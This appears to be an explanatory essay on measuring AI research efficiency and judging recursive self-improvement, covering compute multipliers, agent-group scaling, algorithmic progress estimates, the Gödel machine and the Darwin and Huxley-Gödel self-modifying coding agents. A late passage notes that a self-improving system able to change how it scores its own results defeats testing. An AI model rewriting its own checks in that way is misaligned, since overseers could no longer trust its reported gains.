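The compute multiplier compares how much experimental computing two attempts need to reach the same score. If the expert finishes with 80 points after 40 hours, and a model reaches 80 points after 20 hours and then improves further, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts matched its result with about 7% of its budget, or under three hours.

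This is a version of the threshold rule, with the weaker attempt's final score as the threshold. Both sides always reach this threshold, so nobody has to decide how to score a failure. But the rule always counts the full 40 hours for the weaker attempt. Suppose the expert had reached 80 points after 10 hours and then got stuck, while the model reached 80 after 20 hours and finished with 81. The model would still get a multiplier of 2, although the expert reached 80 first. The multiplier doesn't show that their performance profiles cross.

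Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. On average, it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The multiplier compares experiment time, not the quality of results. It doesn't mean that a laboratory could use fewer than half as many chips, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments run one after another. A longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from results, while extra chips only allow more experiments at once.

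The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the evidence that Opus 5.5 beats the baseline is stronger than the evidence for how large its advantage is. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. Multipliers for different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and Jaffe and Sherburn combine them with a geometric mean, in which 4 on one task and 1/4 on another average to 1. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. A model that was 340 times as efficient as the experts on one of the remaining seven tasks and equal to them on the other six would also average 2.3. Comparing every model and the experts on the same seven tasks gives Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.25.

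The baseline favours the humans in one respect, because it compares the best human attempt on each task with the average of six attempts by the model. Once a model beats the experts' final score, further improvement can't raise its multiplier against them, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare a recent model such as Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.0. They then use Opus 5.0's results to convert the answer into human terms.

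#### The same runs show two rates of progress

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months. *TasteVal* also reports a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of how soon a model reached them. This multiplier has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

These rates can both be right, because a small gain in quality can save a lot of computing. Suppose an expert scores 1.0 after 40 hours, and each halving of the time lowers the score by 0.1. A model that scores 0.1 higher than the expert at every time limit reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. It is 10% better by final score and twice as efficient by computing time. If its lead grows to 0.2, it is 20% better and four times as efficient. Reporting only the efficiency figure therefore makes progress look much faster than reporting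 only the scores.

#### Costs and help outside the count

The 40 hours don't include the Researcher's own reasoning, so a model can generate as many tokens as the time limit allows. Opus 5.5 is still cheaper than an expert when all costs are counted. Its average attempt cost $282, including all the models involved and the chip, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary. A laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result.

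The tasks also provide a quick and accurate score for each attempt, which real research often lacks. In a test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with so few tasks neither fall was statistically significant. The experts in the baseline still had the scoring method, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

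In the transcripts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, a weakness that a clean score may partly hide. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Where results are noisier, failing to check them could waste a lot of experiments.

### Longer thinking and more agents

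A model can often do better by using more computation on each task. Sunehag distinguishes this from training. With the model and procedure fixed, extra computation gives a score at a larger budget on the same performance profile, while training can change the profile itself. An evaluator who compares a new model at a high budget with an old one at a low budget can't tell whether training or the extra computation caused the improvement.

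Jaffe and Sherburn varied the budget for one model, Opus 5.0. In the most demanding version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then needed 1.38 times less experimental compute to reach the same score, but the total cost of a run rose by 53%.

One way to judge such a change is by its cost per gain:

cost per gain = extra cost / extra quality

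If the gain is measured as the improvement in experimental efficiency, each 1% gained through extra thinking raises the cost by 1.4%. The laboratory could instead get about the same benefit by running the ordinary version 38% longer. If cost grows in proportion to the length of a run, this would cost 38% more, which is cheaper than extra thinking. For experiments that need hundreds of chips, extra thinking would be the cheaper option because it would be a small part of the total cost.

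Cost per gain has the usual weakness of ratios, and it also becomes unstable when the gain is small. The 95% interval for the factor of 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18. Because this range includes 1, the extra thinking may have produced no gain, in which case cost per gain would not be meaningful.

The cost figure also depends on details largely unrelated to the model's ability. In early trials, a small change that let the Researcher reuse text it had already processed cut its fees to about a fifth without affecting performance. When Opus 4.8 was both Researcher and Coder, an attempt cost $101 on average, compared with $190 for the usual arrangement, and measured efficiency was about the same. Sunehag treats tokens and money as practical stand-ins whose relation to the actual work depends on how people have built the system.

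#### What a group of agents costs

Another way to use more computing is to run several agents on one problem. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a group of agents in Anthropic's search tool, Claude Research, beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. The group used 3.75 times as many tokens, or about 3% more tokens for each 1% of improvement.

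That figure can't be compared with the 1.4% for longer thinking, because the tests, resources used and gains all differ. It also doesn't show whether the group caused the improvement. Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such systems to their extra tokens, and the comparison leaves out an agent working alone with 3.75 times its usual budget.

Toby Ord's estimate is more informative because it holds the score fixed. He estimates that four agents need about twice as many tokens as one to reach the same score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's explanation of why anyone would use the extra tokens. Each of the four agents needs half as many tokens as the single agent, so if they all work at once, they can in theory finish in half the time.

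Ord describes the general pattern with an exponent, *λ*. Making a group ten times as large is worth as much as giving one agent 10^*λ* times as many tokens, and he puts this at between 3 and 5 times, so *λ* is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use a similar exponent for research teams and call the loss "stepping on toes". Reaching the same score with *N* agents then takes *N*^(1−*λ*) times as many tokens in total and 1/*N*^*λ* of the time:

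| Agents | Total tokens (*λ* = 0.5) | Time (*λ* = 0.5) | Total tokens (*λ* = 0.7) | Time (*λ* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/2.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 2.3 | 1/7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1/10 | 4 | 1/25 |

Ord's figures for 4 and 16 agents fit an exponent of 0.5. The row for 100 agents is an extrapolation of that pattern. Larger groups are less efficient in tokens but more efficient in time, so a laboratory has to know which is scarce before it can choose a group size.

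### Training the same ability with less computing

Researchers measure progress in training by how much less computation a new method needs to produce an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a curve of ability against training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A better method, such as careful filtering of the training data, moves the curve to the left. If the new method needs a third of the compute, switching to it improves the model as much as tripling the compute with the old method would. This is often called a compute-equivalent gain.

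Comparing models from different years requires a common scale of ability, because most tests soon become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as a chess rating system can rate both players and puzzles. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting.

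They then assume that ability depends on training compute *F* as follows:

ability = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*

The number *k* shows how much extra computing helps, and *b* shows how good the training method is. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since the models in each generation shared a training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A rise in *b* does as much for ability as multiplying *F* by e^(rise/*k*), so a year of progress was worth:

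e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

On this estimate, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6 each year, but the figure is very uncertain. The factor is 5 with *k* from the first LLaMA generation, 4 with *k* from the second, and about 20 with *k* from LLaMA 3.1. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. They also assume that *k* is the same for all methods and model sizes, although a new method might help large models more than small ones.

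By these figures, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year on this scale, and better methods account for about 0.3 of that, or a little over half. Calculating this split requires knowing how much computing each model used in training, which outsiders often have to estimate. If the estimate were right for one year's model and three times too high for the next year's, a true 18-fold gain in efficiency would look like a 6-fold gain. If both estimates were three times too high, the errors would cancel out.

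#### What the sixfold estimate leaves out

Ho and colleagues count only the final training run. They leave out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the total would exclude the computing used to train the larger model. But their estimate still omits the experiments researchers ran to find the better method. *TasteVal* counts only those experiments, so a sixfold gain in training and a 2.3-fold gain in research taste apply to different parts of development and can't be multiplied together.

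The estimate also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which generate a lot of text before they answer. If two models had the same amount of training, but one scored higher because it generated ten times as much text before answering, the formula would give that model a higher *b*. The extra text would appear as an improvement in training efficiency, even though a company that answers millions of questions would have to pay for the computing needed to generate it.

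#### Which models to compare

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate is based on models that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which excluded improvements made after pretraining, found a much lower factor of about 3 a year for 2012 to 2023.

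A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose the first model to reach some level wasted nine-tenths of its training compute, and good methods became six times as efficient over the next year. A model trained with good methods at the end of that year could reach the same level with a sixtieth of the compute. That sixtyfold reduction would combine a sixfold improvement in methods with a tenfold saving from avoiding the first model's waste.

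The higher figure is relevant to how quickly competitors can cheaply match a new model, and the lower one to how quickly the best methods improve. Even within one dataset, Ho and colleagues' central estimate rose from 6 to 9 when they followed the models with the highest *b* instead of the most capable models.

#### Loss curves from inside two laboratories

Laboratories rarely publish records of how their training has improved, but two recently did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) plots Anthropic's pretraining loss over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's curve a month earlier. Pachocki proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well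 enough.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss at the end of pretraining measures how well the model can compress text. Researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

A falling loss shows that models are getting better at prediction, but not necessarily that training is becoming more efficient, since a laboratory can lower the loss with either a better method or more computing. The loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Two models with the same loss may differ greatly in what they can do if one has had more reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues' scale includes that difference because it uses the scores of finished models.

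### What a comparable measurement has to report

The measurements differ in nearly every choice:

| Measurement | Quality | Resource counted | Main omissions | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Levels completed | Actions in the game | Thinking and training | Games, prompt and human baseline |
| TasteVal | Score on a research task | Hours of experiments on one chip | The Researcher's tokens and training | Coder, tasks and time limits |
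| Ord's estimate | Benchmark score | Tokens | Building the agents | Score reached |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | Final training run | Experiments and use after training | Ability reached |
| Kaplan's curve | Compression of text | None | Reinforcement learning | Stage of training |

A measurement can omit these facts and still be correct. Counting moves makes sense if each move is risky, and counting hours of experiments makes sense if chips are scarce. But a reader who wants to compare two systems needs several facts besides the headline number.

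A report of an efficiency measurement should specify the system boundary, including the harness, the tools and any helper models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without the Duke harness and 97.1% on the same game with it, so results can depend heavily on what the system includes. The report should also give the amounts of the main resources that the measure leaves out. *TasteVal* does this well by giving dollar figures, which show that the thinking its measure didn't count for Opus 5.5 cost little compared with an expert's salary.

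Reporting quality at several budgets is more useful than reporting a ratio at one, because the system that does better at a small budget may do worse at a large one. An evaluator who reports only a ratio should also give the score at which it was measured, since a threefold saving at an easy score level may disappear at a hard one.

Comparisons with humans need the most explanation. ARC-AGI-3 defines "human level" as the upper-median member of the public, while *TasteVal* defines it as the best of at least two specialists. The evaluator should state who the people were, how many tried, which attempt became the baseline, and what help they had. The evaluator should also state what instructions and feedback the AI system received and any training it had on similar tasks.

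Finally, the evaluator should report the number of tasks and attempts, the averaging method, and the uncertainty in the result. Eight tasks, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, are far too few for a laboratory to tell whether its new model is 10% more efficient than the old one. The laboratory could narrow the interval by running both models on the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty partly cancel out, and by adding tasks before adding attempts at each one.

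## Judging whether a self-modification is an improvement

A self-modifying system's successor has to work on the company's tasks and also look for the next improvement. A change can help with one job and harm the other.

Suppose the swapping planner, which saves 170 kilometres overnight, can turn itself into one of two successors. Planner X saves 175 kilometres, but it no longer records which parts of the program are slow, so it never finds another improvement. Planner Y saves 172 kilometres and keeps the records, and its saving grows by 2 kilometres a month until it reaches 180, the saving of the best route. X saves more each night for the first two months, so a test of tonight's routes would favour X. By the end of the fourth month the two have saved the same total, and after that Y is ahead.

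Choosing the right successor requires predicting what each one would later find. The proposed criteria differ mainly in where that prediction comes from.

### Proof: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will be an improvement. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

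The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also stores axioms, which are statements the proofs may assume. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the designer knows about the environment, which events count as rewards, and the machine's starting code.

The machine's utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

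*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each time step and *T* is the last step. Computation can lower this utility because the axioms can penalize each instruction and because time spent calculating may be time not spent earning rewards. The utility therefore accounts for all of a long set-up phase, whereas guarantees up to a constant ignore it. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts by running AIXI*tl* and has a lever that gives a reward at every press. A short proof could show that the machine should abandon AIXI*tl*'s enormous set-up phase and start pressing the lever.

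#### The theorem it has to prove

The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. The rewriting program may change any of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine runs it only after proving this target theorem for some time *t*:

*u*(start the rewriting program at *t*) > *u*(keep the present program at *t*)

The theorem specifies a time *t* because checking the proof and making the switch also take time. If the machine can't be ready by *t*, it doesn't switch.

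The right-hand side includes everything the present program might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose the machine earns 1 point an hour and has found rewrite A, which would earn 2 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. The searcher would need another 100 hours to find rewrite B, which would earn 3 points an hour.

| Hours of life left | Switch to A now | Wait for B |
|---|---|---|
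| 1,000 | 2,000 points | 2,800 points |
| 150 | 300 points | 250 points |

With 1,000 hours left, the target theorem is false for A, so the machine keeps searching. With 150 hours left, the theorem is true for A, because the machine would find B too late to make up for the wait. If the proof searcher ran at the same speed under A, switching to A with 1,000 hours left would be worth 2,900 points, because the machine could still switch to B later.

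Schmidhuber uses this property to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal if its axioms are consistent. Globally optimal here means that starting the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The comparison also covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need separate criteria for better planning and better self-improvement.

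#### Improvements it can't prove

The theorem gives no bound on the time before the first rewrite. It holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and runs its original program for its whole lifetime.

Some improvements can't be proven useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite is useful can be one of them. Schmidhuber compares this limit to Blum's speed-up theorem and replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. I don't find this convincing, because programmers accept most of their changes based on tests rather than proofs.

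Other improvements have proofs that take too long to find. The initial searcher is a version of Levin's search, so its running time also includes an enormous constant factor. The machine can reduce that factor by rewriting the searcher, and some rewrites may be easy to justify. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the brief delay, without calculating the utility of making the change or of leaving the subroutine alone. But the machine has to find that first proof with the original, slow searcher.

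The available axioms often don't cover practical changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Axioms can also be wrong. If they list a closed bridge as open, the machine could prove that a bad route planner is an improvement.

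### Counting the steps to the best program

Another approach is to score each program by how quickly it leads to the best one. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models a system with a finite list of programs, each of which writes a new program from the list with fixed probabilities. A program's score is the average number of attempts the system needs to get from it to the best program. If the new program has a lower score, it replaces the current one. Otherwise the current program tries again.

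Wang's example has four programs, of which program 1 is the best:

| Current program | Writes 1 | Writes 2 | Writes 3 | Writes 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 4/3 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 8/3 |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | about 3.06 |

The definition looks circular, because the scores depend on which programs the system accepts, and that depends on the scores. Wang avoids the circle by fixing the scores one at a time, starting from the best program:

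1. Program 1 needs no attempts, so its score is 0.
2. If the system accepts only program 1, program 2 needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 attempts on average and program 3 needs 4. Program 4 never gets there. Program 2 has the lowest figure, so its score becomes 4/3.
3. Program 3 can now use program 2 as a stepping stone. It writes program 1 or 2 in half of its attempts, which takes 2 attempts on average. Half of the time the result is program 2, which needs another 4/3, so the total is 2 + 2/3 = 8/3. Program 4 needs 1/0.58 attempts to write program 2 and then another 4/3, or about 3.06. Program 3 is lower, so its score becomes 8/3.
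4. Program 4 never writes program 3, so its score stays at about 3.06.

Program 4 can't write the best program, but its score is only slightly worse than that of program 3, which can write it directly. If program 4 wrote program 2 in 80% of its attempts instead of 58%, its score would be 2.58 and program 3's would be 2.64, so program 4 would rank higher. The score therefore reflects what a program eventually leads to as well as what it produces immediately.

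#### The simulations and their hidden cost

Wang tested the method on randomly generated lists of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The starting program could write any program on the list with equal probability, and each of the others could write between 10 and 100 of them. The average number of attempts grew roughly with the logarithm of the list's length, so each doubling of the list added about the same number of attempts. The system reached the best program in all 100 runs on a list of 2²⁰ programs.

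However, Wang calculated all the scores in advance, and he notes that this took longer than checking every program to find the best. Ignoring constants, the growth rate he gives implies that scoring a list of a million programs takes about 80 million steps, while searching it takes a million checks. The calculation also starts from the best program, so anyone who can do it already knows which program is best. The simulations show that a good score can guide self-improvement very quickly, but not that a system could obtain such a score with a reasonable amount of computation.

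Random links also help, because if each program can write about 55 others, four generations can lead to as many as nine million programs, more than the list contains. Real programs may be connected much less conveniently.

### Trusting a successor that can't be simulated

Wang suggests two ways to avoid calculating every score in advance. A system could test programs on small program-design tasks, or it could reason about a program's future behaviour, including its rewrites. The second is an example of what Fallenstein and Soares call Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that people could predict in detail what a smarter mind would do.

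If the planner could work out every route its successor would choose, it could use those routes itself and wouldn't need the successor. A successor worth having will often choose routes that the present planner can't predict within its own budget. The planner therefore has to rely on general facts about the successor, such as what it searches for and how it checks the results. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't predict its moves against Kasparov, but they had good reasons to expect strong ones.

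Suppose a system relies on proof, and its successor will act only on statements it has proved. The present system could try to show that the successor's actions will be good by proving that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the present system must then prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't even prove its own consistency. It may be able to complete the argument for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

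If a new subroutine provably gives the same outputs as the old one in half the time, the system can accept it as an improvement without relying on new judgement. It is much harder to justify a rewrite that changes how the successor makes decisions without relying on new judgement.

### Recursive gain

Sunehag compares successive versions by the work each needs to make a further improvement. A round of self-modification shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

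- The old version helped to produce the new one, so that changing some part of the old version would have changed the process.
- The new version needs less work than the old one for a comparable next improvement, or it can achieve a larger one without extra work or outside information.

Recursive improvement means positive recursive gain over several generations, with the same evaluator, system boundary and work rule throughout.

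The improvements have to be comparable because a successor may start closer to the goal. Suppose a planner that saves 100 kilometres uses 50 hours of computing to produce one that saves 140. The new planner needs 15 hours to produce one that saves 150. It reaches the goal with less work than its producer would have needed, but it adds 0.67 kilometres of savings per hour of computing, while its producer added 0.8. Sunehag therefore has the evaluator judge each new version against the version that produced it rather than against a fixed target.

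The evaluator must still decide which gains count as equal. Saving ten kilometres is easier on a bad route than on one that is already nearly as short as possible, so an evaluator who counts only kilometres will make late improvers look worse.

#### Why the work can't keep falling

If the size of the gain and the limit on outside information stay the same, the work can fall only a finite number of times, because each reduction saves at least one step and every successful run takes at least one. A system that starts at 735 steps can therefore reduce its work at most 734 times. To continue after that, it has to make larger improvements with the same work, or the evaluator has to change the gain or the information limit.

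A small example from Sunehag starts at 735 instructions. In each round, a program has to find one word in a catalogue that lists all sixteen four-bit words in an arbitrary order. It splits the entries by their first bit, then splits the relevant group by the second bit, and so on. It keeps the other groups as an index for later searches.

| Round | Word to find | Bits read | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
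| 1 | 0000 | 30 | 735 |
| 2 | 1000 | 14 | 598 |
| 3 | 1100 | 6 | 525 |
| 4 | 1110 | 2 | 484 |

Each round makes two more words quick to find, so the gains are equal, while the number of instructions falls. Sunehag also checks what causes this drop. If we undo the first split from round 1, round 2 takes 735 instructions instead of 598, so the whole reduction comes from the index that round 1 built.

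The example proves that a system can meet the definition. It is weak evidence about self-improving software, because the program changes only its index, not itself. Sunehag also chose the requests so that each search after the first would start in a group that the previous search had set aside.

For a real AI project, the evaluator would also have to measure human and machine work separately. Progress can speed up without recursive gain, because adding people and machines to a project can make improvements come faster even when each one takes more work.

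### Testing successors on benchmarks

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with tests. It consists of coding agents that rewrite their own software, while the language model inside them stays the same. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with just one, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
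3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the team describes its language model fees as significant.

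The archive was important because the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a system that accepted only immediate gains would have abandoned that line. When the system always modified the latest working agent instead, one bad change made later improvements harder. In a third version, the original agent wrote all the changes, and the gains came early and then tapered off. This suggests that it was useful to let the agent that writes the changes improve as well.

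The agents' new features included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and using a model to pick the best. These features also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the run, the starting agent solved 19% of the problems and the best agent solved 59.5%. However, making several attempts uses more computing than making one, and the benchmark score doesn't reflect the difference.

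#### Is a better coder a better improver?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding problems will also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but fixing an error that someone else has described is different from deciding which feature an agent needs. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handmade procedure to generate the instructions for each self-modification, so its recursive improvement depends on gains in coding skill also making agents better at self-modification. *Hyperagents* extends the design so that agents can also change how they propose and apply improvements.

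### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's potential by the agents that descend from it. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term the paper takes from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected quality of the agent chosen from its clade when the search ends.

This quantity has a close connection with Schmidhuber's machine. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

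- Only the quality of the final agent matters.
- An agent's expected result on a task is the same whenever it attempts it.
- Proofs cost nothing.
- Every self-modification uses one unit of the budget.

The third assumption leaves out the resources used in deciding, which were part of the original machine's utility function. The theorem is therefore a reason to look at descendants, but it doesn't show that the practical system uses its computing resources well.

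#### Estimating potential from a family's results

The practical system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants so far:

estimated potential = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent P has solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its descendants have solved 10 of 40. Agent Q has solved 8 of 20, and its descendants have solved 28 of 40. P's own score is higher, 60% against 40%. But P's clade, meaning P and its descendants, has solved 22 of 60 tasks, or 37%, while Q's has solved 36 of 60, or 60%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose Q as the next parent. It adds some randomness so that agents with few results can still be chosen.

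The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. It can stop testing a new agent after a few failures and return to an older one, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a fixed set of tasks.

Wang and colleagues measured how well different estimates predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, using a correlation where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. They excluded results that would have made the prediction circular. Their comparison included the Self-Improving Coding Agent, another system that relies on the agents' own scores.

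| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score was a poor guide to what its descendants would achieve. The evidence that clades are a better guide is less consistent, because the size of their advantage depends on whether the correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the correlations on SWE-bench are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.51, so the advantage of clades there is small, but their advantage on Polyglot is larger than with the weighting.

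#### Results and costs

Each method could use up to 800 task attempts, and all of them started from the same agent:

| Method | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

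The reduction in processor time is clearer than the gain in quality, because the SWE-bench scores of 56.7% and 53.3% differ by only two problems out of 60 (34 solved versus 32). Part of the reduction comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, without waiting for each other, rather than from choosing better parents. CPU-hours also exclude the computing that the language models use on their providers' machines.

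In a larger run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On problems from another benchmark that it hadn't seen, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, against 34.8% for the starting agent. These results are good evidence that it is a better coding agent.

Scores have since risen further. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that reached 78.3% on the 60-problem test. That system used a different language model, so the comparison doesn't show which method of self-improvement is better.

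### What the evidence for recursive improvement shows

A score can rise for several reasons besides a better improver. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) discusses two of them.

A system's score can rise through luck alone. Suppose a system tests 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and accepts a change whenever the new score beats the current one. If the random errors in the scores are independent, the system will accept about 4 changes on average, and its final score will exceed its first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the system will appear to have gained about 12.5 points without improving. Real systems usually reuse the same test problems, which makes the errors similar from one version to the next and can reduce the effect. Testing on new problems that weren't used to choose the changes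 can reveal a false gain.

The second explanation is a change in the system that the improver works on. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, and any improver can add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later gain is eight times as large, even though the two improvers are equally good. Near the top of a scale, a better improver may make smaller gains because little room for improvement remains. More data from the same run won't distinguish these explanations if each improver works only on its own version of the system.

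#### The swap test

The most direct way to judge a self-modification is a swap test. An evaluator gives the earlier and the later improver identical copies of the same system and the same budget, then tests the resulting systems on new problems. In one study, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

Few studies go this far. Chen and colleagues searched for papers on recursive self-improvement up to October 17, 2026, and found 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving and tested them.

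| What the study reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Some testing beyond the problems used for development | 81 of 90 |
| Testing on problems that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 |
| At least two complete reruns with such testing or a partly separate test | 20 of 90 |
| A swap test with equal budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 |

The later improver did better in three of those four swap tests, and the fourth had mixed results. Another 19 of the 26 studies made a related comparison, and all of these favoured the new method. Seven of those 19 compared a run in which the improver could change with a run in which it stayed fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the two runs create different agents for the improvers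 to work on.

An AI assistant did much of the initial coding of the studies and made more mistakes than the independent human coder. In a random sample that people checked, only 45% of the self-described recursive studies tested on problems not used for selection, and 14% reported reruns. The audit may therefore overstate the quality of the field's testing. A human coder checked the improver comparisons separately, so the figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable.

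These counts reflect missing evidence, so many of the other improvers may still have become better. But a system that is about to replace its own improver should run a swap test first, preferably from several starting points, because a mistake will affect every later search. For a change that affects only the routes, retesting the routes takes much less work and is usually enough. Neither test is reliable if the system can also change how it scores the results, which the next section discusses.

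### What rewriting can't change

A successor can pass every test it is given and still be wrong. Lu (2026) gives an example in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, using two rules for numbers written in binary. The first rule answers yes if exactly one of the last two digits is 1. The second answers yes if the third digit from the right is 1. The rules agree on 3, 5 and 6, so a successor that had learned the wrong rule would pass tests on all three numbers, but it would get 1 wrong. If a system knows that the right rule belongs to a certain small family, it can choose tests that identify the rule. In this example, testing 1, 3 and 5 would be enough.

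However, no program can choose such tests for every pair of programs. If two programs give different answers on some input, a search will eventually find it. If they always agree, the search never ends, and the system can't in general tell which case it is in. This affects even a rewrite meant only to make the program faster without changing its answers, though a proof may settle the question for a particular rewrite.

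Lu also shows that self-modification can't extend what a system can compute in principle. Any problem that its successors can solve with a given set of resources, such as a stored table or access to an outside service, was already solvable with those resources. This remains true when the system rewrites its own improver. For example, without an outside source of answers, no series of rewrites can produce a program that tells whether any given program will eventually stop.

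This limit does not restrict efficiency, because it does not depend on time or memory. A planner could switch from trying every route to a method a billion times as fast without solving any problem that was unsolvable before. The parcel company's routes are all computable, so only efficiency matters for it.

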